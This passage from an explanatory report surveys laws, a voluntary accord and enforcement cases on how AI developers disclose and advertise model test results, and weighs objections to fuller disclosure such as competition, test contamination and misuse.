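| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December |

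The EU code, from July 2025, has the most detailed rules on testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, companies must elicit a model's abilities thoroughly and usually bring in independent evaluators. Their report to the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This would address much of the 2025 criticism, but mainly for regulators, because the public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

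California's law comes closest to requiring accuracy. It bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a frontier model, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that knowingly understated its model's ability to help with biological weapons could break this rule and have to pay up to $1 million, but the rule doesn't cover exaggerating a model's score on a physics exam. Large developers must also disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for the California law and the EU code.

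The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits' usefulness will depend on their scope, since checking that a company followed its own safety framework is easier than judging whether the framework's tests were any good.

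The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI) has the nearest deadline. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before there is a common standard to audit against.

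### Advertising and investors

Older, more general laws may do more to keep science claims accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. Advertisers also need evidence before they make a factual claim, and if they cite tests, the tests must support the claim. A correct score can still be deceptive if the company advertising it doesn't mention that the model made 32 attempts at each question.

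In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests found it only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. Workado had to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

An earlier case in Texas is closer to science. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a product that used a language model to summarise patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing, but agreed in a 2024 settlement that if it used such measures in its marketing, it would either define them and explain how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor check them.

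US securities law also prohibits false or misleading statements of important facts to investors, and it covers sales of shares in private companies. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system made human order-takers unnecessary, when people had to help with most orders. A developer could face a similar complaint if it told investors that a model had made a discovery "autonomously" when its staff had done much of the work. Investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, and that the statement cost them money.

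These rules have limits. Courts usually treat vague boasts such as "our most powerful model yet" as sales talk, so a company may face less legal risk from a boast than from a precise figure. American courts also protect scientific publications more than advertisements. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a drug company's false-advertising claim over a journal article about a rival's product. It held that scientific conclusions on a disputed question were protected if the data were not fraudulent and the article described the data and methods accurately. That gives companies a legal reason to publish their methods. No regulator or investor appears to have won a case against a leading AI developer over a benchmark score or an announced discovery, so it is unclear how a court would rule on such a claim.

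### Objections to fuller disclosure

Companies argue that disclosure would help their rivals. This is a good reason to keep a training recipe secret, but a rival would learn very little from the number of questions in a test or the name of the grader. The software around the model is a harder case because it can be valuable, but a company can describe what the software does without releasing the code, as OpenAI did for ARC-AGI-3. California's law sensibly lets companies redact secrets but requires them to describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

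IBM's score of 95 is some evidence that a company can be open and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand this information before buying. It also isn't competing to build the most capable model. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top.

Publishing test questions causes a different problem, contamination. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly. The secrecy makes the test informative but also prevents outsiders from rerunning it. The sample is also very small. A model that predicted 15 of the 21 results correctly would score 71%, with a 95%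 confidence interval from about 50% to 86%.

A company can keep its test questions private and still publish how many there are, a sample question, the scoring rule and the error bars. It can also let an outside evaluator run the test, then release the questions once it stops using them. To prove it has not changed them, it could publish an encrypted copy at the start, much as the First Proof mathematicians did with their answers.

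The strongest reason for secrecy is the risk of misuse. Detailed instructions for getting a model's best performance on a virology test could help someone misuse the model. This risk justifies withholding particular prompts and answers and delaying reports of security flaws, but not leaving out sample sizes or the reasoning behind a safety decision. SecureBio published its benchmark results, methods and limitations for GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the model's release, including the weakness in the early version, which OpenAI had fixed by then.
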